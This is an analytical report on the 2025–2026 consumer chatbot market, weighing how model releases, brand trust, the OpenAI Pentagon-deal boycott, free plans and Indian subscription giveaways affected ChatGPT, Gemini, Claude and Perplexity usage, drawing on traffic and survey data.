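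Google's image model, nicknamed Nano Banana, had a much more visible effect. Google released it in late August 2025, and Gemini's web visits rose 46% from August to September, to 1.1 billion, according to TechRadar's *Google Gemini just saw a 46% spike in traffic* (2025). Visits rose again in October, to about 1.18 billion.

TechRadar suggests that Gemini benefited from a backlash against ChatGPT, which had begun switching users to a different model when it detected signs of distress. It doesn't mention the image model. The backlash is unlikely to be the main cause of Gemini's September surge, because OpenAI was still explaining the change on 3 October and ChatGPT's own visits also grew in September.

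Google's promotion of Gemini in search and Chrome is a more serious alternative explanation for Gemini's rise. Similarweb's *ChatGPT vs Claude vs Gemini vs Perplexity* (2026) notes that the rise coincided with the promotion in search, so the image model may not explain all of it.

One reason for the difference between the two image generators may be that ChatGPT had fewer people left to attract. Most people who were curious about chatbots had already tried it, so a striking new feature mainly gave existing users something else to do. Many people who knew Google, by contrast, had never used Gemini.

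### Gemini 3 and the "code red"

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. Gemini's share of weekly app downloads rose in the following days, according to Sensor Tower data reported by The Information. Soon afterward, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared an internal "code red", telling staff to focus on ChatGPT and delay other projects.

Gemini's monthly users grew by about 30% between August and November, to 346 million, while ChatGPT's grew by about 5%, to 810 million. Gemini 3 came out too late to explain much of Gemini's gain.

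Gemini's growth continued after the release of Gemini 3, and its monthly web visits passed 2 billion in January 2026, according to preliminary data reported by Fortune. But growth slowed from about 25% a month between August and October to about 20% a month between October and January. Gemini 3 may have helped sustain the growth, but it did not start it or noticeably speed it up.

Google was also advertising heavily, and Similarweb found that its spending on paid search ads for Gemini rose sharply in December and January. The Decoder's *ChatGPT bleeds market share as Claude posts explosive monthly growth* attributes Gemini's gains over the year to spring 2026 largely to Google's promotion on Android, including notifications that led people from searches into Gemini chats. The "code red" shows that OpenAI took the competition seriously, but it doesn't show whether Google was winning users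 with a better model or better placement, since either would have given OpenAI reason to worry.

### Claude's three releases and GPT-6.1 Sol

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September and Haiku 5.5 on 7 October. Claude's web visits rose 24% from September to October, to 1.25 billion. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, and ChatGPT's visits rose 2% from September to October, compared with 4% between the same months of 2025.

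October has one more day than September, so it is better to compare daily averages:

| Change in average daily web visits, September to October 2026 | |
|---|---|
| Claude | Up 20% |
| ChatGPT | Down 1% |
| All six of Claude's rivals | Down 2% |

Something specific to Claude must have caused its rise, because a seasonal increase would have lifted the other chatbots too. The growth was also widespread, at 19% in the United States and 24% worldwide. The new models are the most likely cause. Anthropic also faced little new competition from Google, which at first limited its Gemini 4 models to cybersecurity defenders and partners.

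But Anthropic's releases don't always have this effect. It released Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, and Claude's visits fell 2% in August, when many people were on vacation. Three models in 16 days may have attracted more attention than one. Developers also pay a fortieth as much for Haiku 5.5's output as for Opus 5.5's, and a cheap model could make it easier for Anthropic to give free users more. Momentic's data can't show which release mattered, or whether the cause was something else.

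GPT-6.1 Sol was a smaller release than its version number might suggest. It is the middle tier of OpenAI's GPT-6 line, below GPT-6 Astra, and many people using ChatGPT's default settings may not have noticed the change. The most obvious improvement for developers was the lower price of $10 per million output tokens (small pieces of text), compared with $30 for GPT-5.5.

A better model can also increase revenue without increasing visits much. Willison quotes a press report that OpenAI's annualized revenue had risen 35% in the quarter to date, to more than $40 billion, after it launched GPT-5.6 in July. ChatGPT's web visits rose only about 8% between July and September. OpenAI's revenue includes sales to businesses and developers, who have more reason than most consumers to care about a new model.

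### What happened when developers had a choice

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) examines how new models affected usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers and other users can easily switch between hundreds of models through one connection. Fradkin collected OpenRouter's public figures for daily use of 249 models between 11 January and 11 April 2025. The figures count tokens, so a long programming task weighs more than a short question.

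| Release | What happened to the new model | What happened to other models |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 5 February | Use soon exceeded that of every comparison model | No clear decline |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February | Rapid adoption | Use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, with no obvious change for DeepSeek, GPT-4o or Llama |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March | Rapid adoption, but less use than Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No clear decline |

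Use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the two Gemini models jumped after their release, then leveled off or grew more slowly within a few weeks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly replaced Anthropic's previous model. Fradkin interprets the two Gemini releases as market expansion, although the early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was free and had usage limits, so its long-term effect was uncertain.

The evidence for expansion is weaker than it looks. Economists measure substitution with the diversion ratio:

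diversion ratio = use the rival lost ÷ use the new model gained

The rival's loss has to be measured against what its use would have been without the new release. Suppose a rival would have grown from 100 units to 120, but stayed at 100 because a new model arrived and gained 80. The diversion ratio is 20 ÷ 80, or 25%, even though the rival's use never fell. This matters because total use on OpenRouter grew from around 50 billion tokens a day to more than 250 billion during the study, so a model with flat use was losing share quickly. Some of that loss may have been diversion.

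Fradkin acknowledges other limits. Another event, such as a large app joining OpenRouter, could have changed demand in the same weeks. Programming tools and apps for chatting with fictional characters account for a disproportionate share of the traffic, and OpenRouter has no data on people using ChatGPT's own app or website.

Consumers probably switch to another company's model more slowly than developers do. A developer can try a new model by changing a setting, while a ChatGPT user has to hear about Claude, open an account and learn a different product. Consumers move from one Claude model to the next even more easily than developers, because the company can upgrade everyone at once. This is one reason a release may have no effect on visits.

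Fradkin's results also suggest that no one model was best for everyone. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet ($1.25 versus $3 per million input tokens) and scored higher on a programming benchmark (72.9% versus 60.4%), but developers used it less. They may have valued something the benchmark didn't measure, or their programming tools may have worked better with Claude.

### Claude's niche in coding

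Consumers also favor different chatbots for different tasks. Zou asked US AI users in June 2026 to name the chatbot they relied on most for each of six kinds of task. For coding, 39% named ChatGPT, 33% named Claude and 15% named Gemini. Claude was the primary assistant for only 7% of users overall.

Coding makes Claude more important than its overall share suggests. In Zou's sample, 60% of people working in the information industry used AI for coding, as did 29% of people in other industries. If about 30% of all AI users use it for coding, and 33% of those rely mainly on Claude, then roughly 10% of all AI users rely mainly on Claude for coding. Only 7% call Claude their primary assistant, so at least 3% of AI users seem to use Claude for coding and other assistants for most other tasks.

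The quality of Claude's answers is a plausible reason people choose it. In a survey, people who mainly used Claude were more likely than users of other chatbots to say they chose their chatbot because it suited their needs, and less likely to cite habit. But Anthropic has also concentrated on products for programmers, and some people may use Claude at home because their employer provides it at work. The survey doesn't separate these reasons from quality.

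In Similarweb's data, programming makes up a larger part of activity on both Claude and Gemini than on ChatGPT, and activity on Gemini is about as technical as on Claude. In Zou's survey, by contrast, people were less likely to choose Gemini for coding than for looking things up. Similarweb classifies the topics of people's activity, while Zou asks which chatbot they prefer for a task, so the two measures can differ. Claude's lead over Gemini as the preferred chatbot for coding is large enough to take seriously, but people also use other chatbots for technical work.

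A niche also limits how far a chatbot can grow. Even if everyone who codes with AI chose Claude, it would be the main coding assistant for only about three in ten AI users. To overtake ChatGPT, Claude would need many of them to use it for other questions too, or it would need to attract people who never write code.

### When a gain lasts

Claude's growth in spring 2026 shows that a surge can become a lasting gain. Visits nearly tripled between February and April, partly during a boycott of ChatGPT, so model quality was not the only cause. Like DeepSeek, Claude ran short of computing capacity. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* describes heavy users in late March who reached their five-hour limits in 20 minutes. Asplund (2026), in *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle*, reported that developers were leaving Claude Opus 4.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5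 because Claude's performance had worsened and its limits had tightened.

Growth in visits to Claude stopped in May, but visits did not collapse. In *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*, Rijo (2026) reports that returning users made up 74% of Claude's visitors in August, up from 62% a year earlier, and that less than half a percent of its traffic came from advertising.

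Similarweb also found that the proportion of new users still visiting Claude after six months had risen from 25% to 45%. Since the data end in August 2026, this figure covers only people who first visited by about February. It doesn't show how many of those who arrived in March and April will stay, though the steady traffic since May is a good sign.

Model quality alone probably doesn't explain the difference between DeepSeek and Claude. DeepSeek's visitors came during a few days of intense publicity, and many had no particular task in mind. Many of Claude's users regularly used it for work, and a programmer who uses a chatbot every day has a reason to put up with limits for a while.

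A release is therefore most likely to produce a spike when people come to see something new, and a lasting gain when it improves something they do every week and the company has enough computing power to serve them. Even then, the OECD brief's data on models suggest that rivals can catch up within a few months, so a company has little time to get people into the habit of using its better model.

By that standard, Claude's October gain is too recent to judge. If it came mostly from curiosity, visits should fall back toward 1 billion a month by early 2027. If the new users have started using Claude for regular work, visits should stay near 1.25 billion even after OpenAI and Google release better models.

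## Brand, trust and public controversies

Few people carefully compare chatbots before choosing one, so many may pick a name they know or a company they trust. ChatGPT has been the best-known chatbot from the start. OpenAI, which makes it, faced a boycott in early 2026, which gives some idea of how much damage to a company's reputation affects the use of its chatbot.

### What ChatGPT gained by being first

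ChatGPT had almost no direct rivals in its first months, so many people learned what a chatbot was by using it. Pearl (2026), in *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half*, writes that around 2023 the name looked likely to become a genericized trademark, a brand name used for a whole type of product. Such a name helps its owner because people who want a chatbot may type it into an app store without considering the alternatives. Pearl no longer hears people say "just ChatGPT it", but that is one journalist's impression.

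A brand can matter when people first hear of a chatbot, when they decide to try it, and when they choose which one to rely on. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* measured something close to each of these among US AI users in June 2026:

| Chatbot | Have heard of it | Used it in the past month | Primary assistant | Users as a share of those who know it | Primary users as a share of users |
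|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.9% | 85.7% | 58.2% | 87% | 68% |
| Gemini | 95.8% | 77.4% | 25.4% | 81% | 33% |
| Claude | 79.4% | 34.1% | 7.0% | 43% | 21% |
| Meta AI | 77.4% | 20.5% | 0.6% | 26% | 3% |

Past-month use is not quite the same as trial, because it leaves out people who tried a chatbot earlier and gave up on it.

Almost as many AI users have heard of Gemini as of ChatGPT, so name recognition no longer explains much of the gap between them. If Gemini were as well known as ChatGPT and nothing else changed, its share of primary users would rise only from 25.4% to about 26%. If it also had as many users as ChatGPT, its share would be about 28%. The other 30 points of the gap arise because Gemini users are much less likely to make Gemini their primary chatbot than ChatGPT users are to make ChatGPT theirs.

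Claude loses more people in the steps before they start using it. If as many people used Claude as use ChatGPT, and the same proportion of Claude's users still made it their primary chatbot, its share of primary users would be about 18% instead of 7%. Meta AI is about as well known as Claude, but far fewer of the people who know of it use it.

ChatGPT turns a high share of its users into primary users, but this rate doesn't measure the value of its brand, because the survey counts people the same way whether they stay for good answers, out of habit, or because other chatbots seem like imitations. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) points to other reasons: ChatGPT users rated its interface and its fit with their workflow as more important reasons for adopting it than better answers. Researchers could isolate the effect of the name by asking people to rate the same answers with and without the chatbots'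 names attached.

### Claude may be overrepresented in the survey

Claude does less well in polls that recruit people at random. SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) describes surveys of about 1,000 US adults in February and May 2026. In May, 90% had heard of ChatGPT, 85% of Gemini and 42% of Claude, according to PPC Land (2026).

These percentages cover all adults, including those who don't use AI, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. In the same poll, 65% of adults had used an AI chatbot in the past week. Even if the 42% who had heard of Claude were all weekly AI users, they would make up only 65% of that group (42 ÷ 65), compared with 79% in Zou's sample a month later.

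The usage figures show a similar pattern. Dividing each chatbot's weekly users in the poll by all weekly AI users gives 66% for ChatGPT, 58% for Gemini and 14% for Claude. These shares are about three quarters of Zou's past-month figures for ChatGPT and Gemini, but only two fifths for Claude. If Claude's weekly share were also three quarters of its monthly share, about 18% of AI users would have used it in the past month, roughly half of Zou's 34%.

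Zou's paid volunteers may be unusually likely to use Claude, so Claude's 7% share of primary users could also be too high. Comparisons between Claude users and non-users are less affected, because they don't depend on how many of each are in the sample.

### Who trusts which chatbot

Zou asked people to rank the chatbots by trust and then compared them in pairs, counting only people who ranked both:

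| Pair | People who ranked both | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and ChatGPT | 592 | Claude, 59% to 41% |
| Claude and Gemini | 535 | Claude, 66% to 34% |
| ChatGPT and Gemini | 1,081 | ChatGPT, 60% to 40% |
| ChatGPT and Copilot | 556 | ChatGPT, 61% to 39% |
| Gemini and Copilot | 574 | Gemini, 57% to 43% |

With 592 people, the margin of error is about 4 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain Claude's lead over ChatGPT. But those 592 are only 30% of the sample, and someone who trusts ChatGPT and leaves Claude out of the ranking doesn't lower Claude's result.

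ChatGPT leads in the number of people who trust it. Counting both users and non-users of each chatbot, roughly 74% of AI users place ChatGPT among their three most trusted chatbots, compared with 44% for Claude. The gap is small among each chatbot's own users (about 78% for ChatGPT and 76% for Claude) and larger among people who know the chatbot but don't use it (54% and 41%).

Claude has the largest gap in trust between users and non-users of any chatbot, at 35 points, and Zou concludes that challengers have to earn trust through use. But ChatGPT also has a gap of 24 points, and its users trust it about as much as Claude's users trust Claude. Claude's gap is larger because a smaller share of non-users trust it than trust ChatGPT.

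The gap also doesn't show that using Claude makes people trust it. For every 100 people who know Claude, the survey implies the following:

| | Trust Claude (top three) | Don't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use it | 33 | 10 | 43 |
| Don't use it | 23 | 34 | 57 |
| Total | 56 | 44 | 100 |

Using Claude may have led people to trust it, but the table would be the same if 56 people had trusted Claude from the start, nobody had changed their mind, and those 56 were about two and a half times as likely as the others to use it.

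People who stop trusting a chatbot may also stop using it. Those who quit ChatGPT in protest in March 2026 could have been distrustful non-users by June, which would have made the remaining users look more trusting. Zou acknowledges that separating these explanations would require following people over time or giving some of them a trial.

Distrust often has little effect on what people do. More than 80% of Zou's respondents were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection. The Pew Research Center found in February 2026 that 49% of US adults used chatbots, up from about a third in 2024, even though large majorities lacked confidence in the companies building AI (The Next Web, 2026).

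### The Pentagon agreement

Anthropic had been supplying Claude to the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive publicly rejected the department's new terms in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). The company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons and lost its contract the next day, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

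Hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement. The contract was worth up to $200 million, according to *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

OpenAI claimed it had secured the two limits Anthropic wanted, plus a third on high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) argues that running the models only in the cloud, with OpenAI's safety systems and staff involved, makes the limits more enforceable than those in earlier agreements. But the contract allows "all lawful purposes" and bars the AI from independently directing weapons only where law or policy requires human control. The Intercept (2026) objected that the public had no proof the limits would hold. On 2 March OpenAI added an explicit ban on intentional surveillance of Americans.

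Many people called for a boycott. Some also cited OpenAI president Greg Brockman's $25 million donation to a pro-Trump political group. Axios reported that an existing campaign called QuitGPT gained about 10,000 Instagram followers after the news.

### What the boycott figures measure

The most widely quoted figure is a 295% rise in uninstalls of ChatGPT's app, from Sensor Tower's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). It means that the number of US uninstalls on Saturday 28 February was almost four times the previous day's. Digiday's *In graphic detail* repeats the percentage but leaves out that it covers a single day.

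Daily uninstalls seem to vary a lot. Lee gives an average daily increase of 9% over the previous 30 days, but steady growth at that rate would have multiplied uninstalls by 13 in a month. Averages of daily changes can be misleading because a rise of 50% followed by a fall of 33% averages about 8% a day with no overall growth. Lee's average for 28 February to 3 March is more reliable, and it was three times the average for the previous 30 days.

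Lee doesn't say how many people removed the app. Some may have kept their accounts and continued to use ChatGPT on the web.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also reported Sensor Tower's finding that one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose 775% that Saturday. According to Lee's later figures, ChatGPT received just over 5,000 one-star reviews on Monday, 480% more than on Sunday, and Sunday's number was double Saturday's. These figures imply that the 775% rise was from about 50 reviews to about 430.

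ChatGPT's daily US app users fell 13% from Friday to Saturday, and its US web visits fell 16%. Part of the decline was probably the normal weekend dip, since many people use chatbots for work or school. Lee also reports that ChatGPT's web visits on Sunday were 17% lower than a week earlier, but gives the earlier date as 23 February, which was a Monday. Claude's US web visits rose 6% between the same two dates, which is more impressive because the later date fell on a weekend.

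The data firms agree that Claude's US downloads surged, but not on when they overtook ChatGPT's:

| Data firm | Claude's US downloads | ChatGPT's US downloads | When Claude passed ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor Tower | Up 51% on 28 February | Down 13% on 28 February and 5% on 1 March | 2 March |
| Appfigures | Up 88% on 28 February | Not reported | 28 February |
| Similarweb | Up 69% on 1 March, to 185,510 | Up 4% on 1 March, to 312,210 | Not by 1 March |

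The Appfigures estimates come from Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT*, and Similarweb's come from Digiday. Sensor Tower and Similarweb disagree about whether ChatGPT's downloads rose or fell on 1 March.

Claude reached first place on the US chart of free iPhone apps on 28 February. Chart position reflects new downloads much more than total use. Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT's worldwide app audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's. On Monday 2 March, Claude's daily users rose 10% and ChatGPT's rose 3%, so ChatGPT added about 18 times as many daily users as Claude.

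QuitGPT claimed in March that more than 1.5 million people had taken action, which included sharing messages as well as canceling subscriptions. Even if all of them had left ChatGPT, they would have been less than 0.2% of its 900 million weekly users. The campaign was still active in June, when Caswell described it as youth-led in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (2026). By then it counted 700,000 pledges to cancel ChatGPT, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026).

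### How much use moved to Claude

Momentic reports that Claude's worldwide web visits rose 111% from February to March. March has three more days, so the daily average rose 91%.

Between February and April, Claude gained about 17 million visits a day and ChatGPT lost about 8 million. Even if every visit ChatGPT lost had gone to Claude, those visits would account for less than half of Claude's gain. Claude could have taken more than 8 million daily visits from ChatGPT if ChatGPT would otherwise have grown, or fewer if some of the lost visits went to Gemini or to no other chatbot.

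Daniel McCarthy, a marketing professor who coauthored the study of app use by Cohen and colleagues, saw a similar pattern in user numbers. He said in *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum* (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2026) that OpenAI's active users were "basically flat in the immediate aftermath" while Anthropic's rose sharply. He attributed this to a wave of new attention that expanded the whole market.

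OpenAI's overall audience did not shrink much. New users could have offset the losses from a large boycott, and many people may have downloaded Claude without giving up ChatGPT.

The analytics firm Pulsar scored how positive online discussion of each company was, out of 100. OpenAI's score fell from 55.5 before the agreement to 49.3 afterward, while Anthropic's rose from 61.2 to 63.9, Digiday reported. Although the controversy affected OpenAI's image more than Anthropic's, it increased the use of Claude much more than it reduced the use of ChatGPT.

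### Did the gain last?

Claude kept its new traffic, with close to a billion web visits a month from May to September.

Surveys of American adults also suggest a lasting increase in Claude use, though they are less precise. Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos found that the share who had used Claude in the past week was 3.0% in early March, 4.4% in mid-March and 4.3% in early April. Each survey included only about 50 to 90 Claude users. The upward trend is barely statistically significant on its own, and it isn't significant after correcting for the fact that trends were tested for ten chatbots. The first survey also took place after the boycott had begun, so it isn't a true baseline. In its full results, Ipsos (2026) put ChatGPT at 31% and Gemini at 21%.

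In SSRS polls, weekly use of Claude rose from 4% of adults in early February to 9% in mid-May. Despite the boycott, weekly use of ChatGPT rose by more percentage points over the same period, from 36% to 43%.

The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reported in June that card payments also showed growth, with 75% more US consumers paying for Claude than in January.

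### Advertising and other causes

Claude was becoming more popular before the boycott. It ranked 124th among free iPhone apps in the United States on 28 January, according to Lee. OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* reports that it ranked 42nd just before Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements in early February. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic used the advertisements to mock OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT and to promise that Claude would have none. Claude then spent most of February in the top 20, according to Digiday.

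Awareness of Claude followed a similar path, doubling from 21% of US adults in early February to 42% in May. Edison Research, the SSRS unit that runs the polls, found that awareness had already risen by 58% by mid-February, and attributed the rise partly to the advertisements and the dispute with the Pentagon. That rise would put awareness at about 33%, so more than half of the three-month gain came before OpenAI signed its agreement.

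In both February and May, about a fifth of the people who had heard of Claude used it weekly (4 ÷ 21 and 9 ÷ 42). The advertisements and the controversy may therefore have helped Claude mostly by making it better known, rather than by persuading people who already knew it.

Product changes are another possible cause. Lee notes that Anthropic had recently made switching easier by letting users import a chatbot's memories of them. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* (2026) also cites product launches, and reports that the steepest rise in new paying subscribers came between late January and the end of February. Most of that period was before the boycott. Similarweb cautioned that the defense dispute might not be the only reason for the jump in downloads.

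The boycott almost certainly caused some of the jump at the end of February, because downloads, reviews and uninstalls all changed within a day or two of the news. Its contribution to later growth is much less certain. Claude gained 9.5 million daily web visits in March and another 7.7 million in April, when the news was a month old. Over the year to October 2026, its visits grew by about 600% outside the United States and 371% inside it. An American political dispute should have had its greatest effect at home, so most of the year's growth probably had other causes.

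## Free plans, giveaways, subscriptions and advertising

Most people use chatbots without paying, but every answer takes computing power that somebody has to pay for. Subscribers, advertisers, investors or the owner's other businesses can subsidize the free tier, and the amount of money available limits how good a free chatbot can be.

### What a company can afford to give away

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users and 50 of them pay $20 a month. If each subscriber costs $8 a month to serve, the company has 50 × $12 = $600 left for the other 950 users, or about $0.63 each. In general:

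affordable cost per free user = p × (P − c) ÷ (1 − p) + a

Here p is the proportion of users who pay, P is the price, c is the cost of serving a subscriber, and a is the advertising income per free user. Without advertising, some invented cases look like this:

| Users who pay | Monthly price | Monthly cost per subscriber | Affordable monthly cost per free user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $20 | $8 | $0.63 |
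| 10% | $20 | $8 | $1.33 |
| 5% | $8 | $3 | $0.26 |

Whether $0.63 is enough depends mostly on the model. Suppose a free user sends 200 messages a month, and for each message the model reads 2,000 tokens, including the earlier conversation, and writes 400. At the developer prices Momentic lists for October 2026, this would cost $0.08 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and $0.80 with GPT-6.1 Terra. The company in the first row could easily give away the smaller model but would lose money on the larger one. Developer prices probably include some profit, so they are only a rough guide to what the companies spend.

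Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports a projection that OpenAI will spend $14.1 billion on running its models in 2026, up from $8.4 billion in 2025. That is a little over $1 a month for each of ChatGPT's roughly one billion weekly users. The average free user probably costs less, because the total also includes subscribers and business customers, who tend to use the models more heavily.

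OpenAI's investors still cover a large part of its spending. Sacra cites a Financial Times report that the company expects to spend $278 billion more between 2026 and 2030 than it takes in. Much of that is for computing infrastructure, so the figure doesn't measure how much OpenAI subsidizes free users. Google can pay for Gemini with its profits from search advertising, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can do.

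### Three free plans

The free plans differ most in how they limit use. The details for ChatGPT are from October to December 2026, and the models and message limits for Gemini and Claude are from September.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-6 Luna | Gemini 3.6 Flash, with varying access to 3.1 Pro | Sonnet 5 and Haiku |
| Text messages | Unlimited, subject to safeguards against abuse | Limited by computing used, with a five-hour and a weekly allowance | About 40 to 45 per five-hour session |
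| Images, files and research | Separate limits for each tool | Drawn from the same allowance | No image generator comparable to the other two |
| Advertising | Yes, in many countries | None mentioned in Google's list of limits | None |

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) give 8 October as the date of the move to GPT-6 Luna, but its *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* still lists the older GPT-5.6 Luna. Dupple's *10 Best Free AI Tools in 2026 (No Credit Card Needed)* (2026) is the source for the Gemini and Claude models and for Claude's message limit. Its figure for the limit is approximate because Anthropic doesn't publish exact limits.

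None of the three companies gives free users unrestricted access to its best model. Even Anthropic's Pro plan doesn't include the company's Fable models in its usage limits, so Pro subscribers have to buy extra credits to use them. Google sets its paid limits as multiples of the free limit, from 2 times on the cheapest plan to 80 times on the most expensive.

ChatGPT's free plan is the most generous for someone who asks many short questions. Claude's may suit someone with a few difficult ones, because it uses Sonnet, a middle-sized model, while ChatGPT's uses GPT-5.6 Luna, which Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) describes as the smallest of its family.

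### When free plans improved or tightened

OpenAI made the biggest change. In June 2026, it still limited free use of GPT-5.5 within each five-hour window. *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) then announced unlimited text chats for free users from the week of 10 August, along with a better default model and a button that makes the model reason for longer. In OpenAI's own tests on financial, medical and legal questions, the new model's answers were 62% less likely to contain a factual error than those of GPT-5.5 Instant.

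Momentic's growth rates imply that ChatGPT's US web visits rose about 19% between July and September, compared with 1% for Gemini and 3% for Claude. The cause seems specific to ChatGPT and could well be the new free plan, but that alone wouldn't explain why ChatGPT's visits rose only about 6% outside the United States, where free users got the same improvements. Another possible cause is the start of the American school year, which falls in the same period and may benefit ChatGPT more than its rivals.

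Visits are also a poor measure of a message limit's effect. Someone who reaches the limit at noon and comes back at five makes two visits, but might have finished in one without the limit. Removing the limit could increase messages while reducing visits.

Google moved in the other direction on 17 May 2026, when it replaced fixed daily numbers of prompts with limits based on computing use. A long conversation or a video now uses up the allowance faster than a short question. Gemini's web visits peaked that month and were 9% lower by October. 9to5Google (2026) reported complaints, but found that paying users were worst affected and called the free tier "arguably generous". Since most Gemini users don't pay, the new limits are unlikely to explain the whole decline.

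Claude's free plan improved twice in 2026 with no clear effect on traffic. According to Gmelius, an email software company, Anthropic opened several paid features to free users in February, including Projects, which keeps related chats and files together. In late June, Anthropic reportedly made Sonnet 5 the free default. Engadget's *Claude AI* (2026) had listed Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 as the free models earlier that month. Claude's visits rose quickly after the February change, but so much else happened in those weeks that it is unclear how much the free features contributed, if at all. After the June change, visits stayed almost flat until October.

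### Three giveaways in India

India looks like a good place to test whether free subscriptions win users, because OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all gave away paid plans there within four months of one another:

| Plan | Who could get it | Start | Free period | Value at list price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Pro | Customers of the mobile network Airtel | July 2025 | 12 months | About ₹17,000 |
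| Google AI Pro, which includes Gemini | Eligible customers of Jio, Airtel's larger rival | October 2025 | 18 months | ₹35,100 |
| ChatGPT Go | Anyone who signed up during the promotion | 4 November 2025 | 12 months | ₹4,788 |

*OpenAI, Google, Microsoft* (Bordoloi, 2025) is the source for the value of the Jio offer. The value of ChatGPT Go is its normal monthly price of ₹399 multiplied by 12.

Indian shares from before July 2025 would make the best baseline, but Momentic's country figures are for September 2026 only. The next best comparison is with the rest of the market in that month:

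| Share of visits to the seven websites, September 2026 | India | Worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 64.1% | 57.4% |
| Gemini | 20.2% | 25.6% |
| Claude | 11.7% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The value of the free plans did not match how well each chatbot did in India. Google gave away a plan worth about seven times as much as OpenAI's, yet Gemini's share was lower in India than worldwide. Perplexity had the earliest offer, and its share in India was the same as its worldwide share. Claude, which was not part of any of the three offers, had a higher share in India than worldwide.

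ChatGPT's high share in India could be a result of its giveaway, but its share was about as high in Brazil (65.1%) and the Philippines (62.2%), and it may have been just as high in India before the giveaway. The three offers may also have partly canceled one another out, since many people were eligible for more than one.

This evidence covers only websites. Jio and Airtel sell phone service, so their customers are especially likely to use an app, and a giveaway could have greatly increased app use without changing these shares. Some people may also have claimed Google's plan mainly for its online storage.

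The September figures are also too early to show what happens when ChatGPT Go stops being free. Business Today's *Your free ChatGPT Go year may end soon* (2026) reported that the first subscriptions would be a year old on 4 November. They renew at ₹399 a month unless the user cancels, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026). Google's 18-month subscriptions start to run out in spring 2027.

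OpenAI has tried to keep subscribers from leaving by offering them discounts. *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that some subscribers who began to cancel were offered a price of ₹99 a month for three months. The offer could appear after they gave price as their reason and named Gemini as the alternative.

The expiry may have little effect on how much Indians use ChatGPT. Free and Go users now get the same basic model and unlimited text chats, so someone who lets Go lapse mainly loses higher limits on tools. OpenAI could therefore lose most of its Indian Go subscribers without losing many visits.

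How long OpenAI would take to recover the cost of a free year depends on how many people renew. If, for example, each free subscription costs an extra ₹50 a month, the year costs ₹600 per person. If 5% of people then renew at ₹399 a month and cost ₹100 a month to serve, the profit is about ₹15 a month for each person who took the offer (5% × ₹299), and OpenAI would need 40 months to recover the cost. If 20% renewed, it would need 10 months.

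### Did expired giveaways cause Perplexity's decline?

Perplexity's worldwide web visits fell 60% in the year to October 2026, and the end of the Airtel subscriptions might seem an obvious explanation. The timing doesn't fit. The first of those subscriptions could not have expired before mid-July 2026, but by then most of the fall had already happened:

| | October 2025 | April 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
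|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's worldwide web visits (millions) | 219 | About 155 | About 104 | 88 |

Of the 131 million lost visits, only about 16 million were lost after July, so expired subscriptions could account for at most about an eighth of the decline. Perplexity's visits also fell 45% in the United States, where Airtel's offer didn't apply.

The giveaways may have contributed to Perplexity's decline in a different way, by temporarily raising its share beforehand. Its share of visits to the seven websites rose from 1.8% in May 2025 to 2.6% in October. If many Airtel customers claimed the offer, tried Perplexity for a few weeks and lost interest, visits would have dropped long before the subscriptions ran out. Monthly data on Indian traffic for 2025 and 2026 would show whether visits fell that early.

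Student offers are even harder to evaluate. In August 2025, just before Gemini's rapid growth, Google began giving university students in the United States, Japan, Indonesia, South Korea and Brazil a free year of AI Pro. A year later Gemini had about 35% of web visits in Japan and Indonesia, but 26% in Brazil and less than 17% in the United States. Google later extended the offer to other countries, which left no clean comparison group. The first student subscriptions ended in August 2026, so their expiry could not have started the decline in Gemini's share after June.

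### Who pays for a chatbot

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* found these payment rates among US users in June 2026:

| Share of each chatbot's users | Pay themselves | Plan from employer or school | Any paid plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 23% | 11% | 34% |
| ChatGPT | 25% | 7% | 32% |
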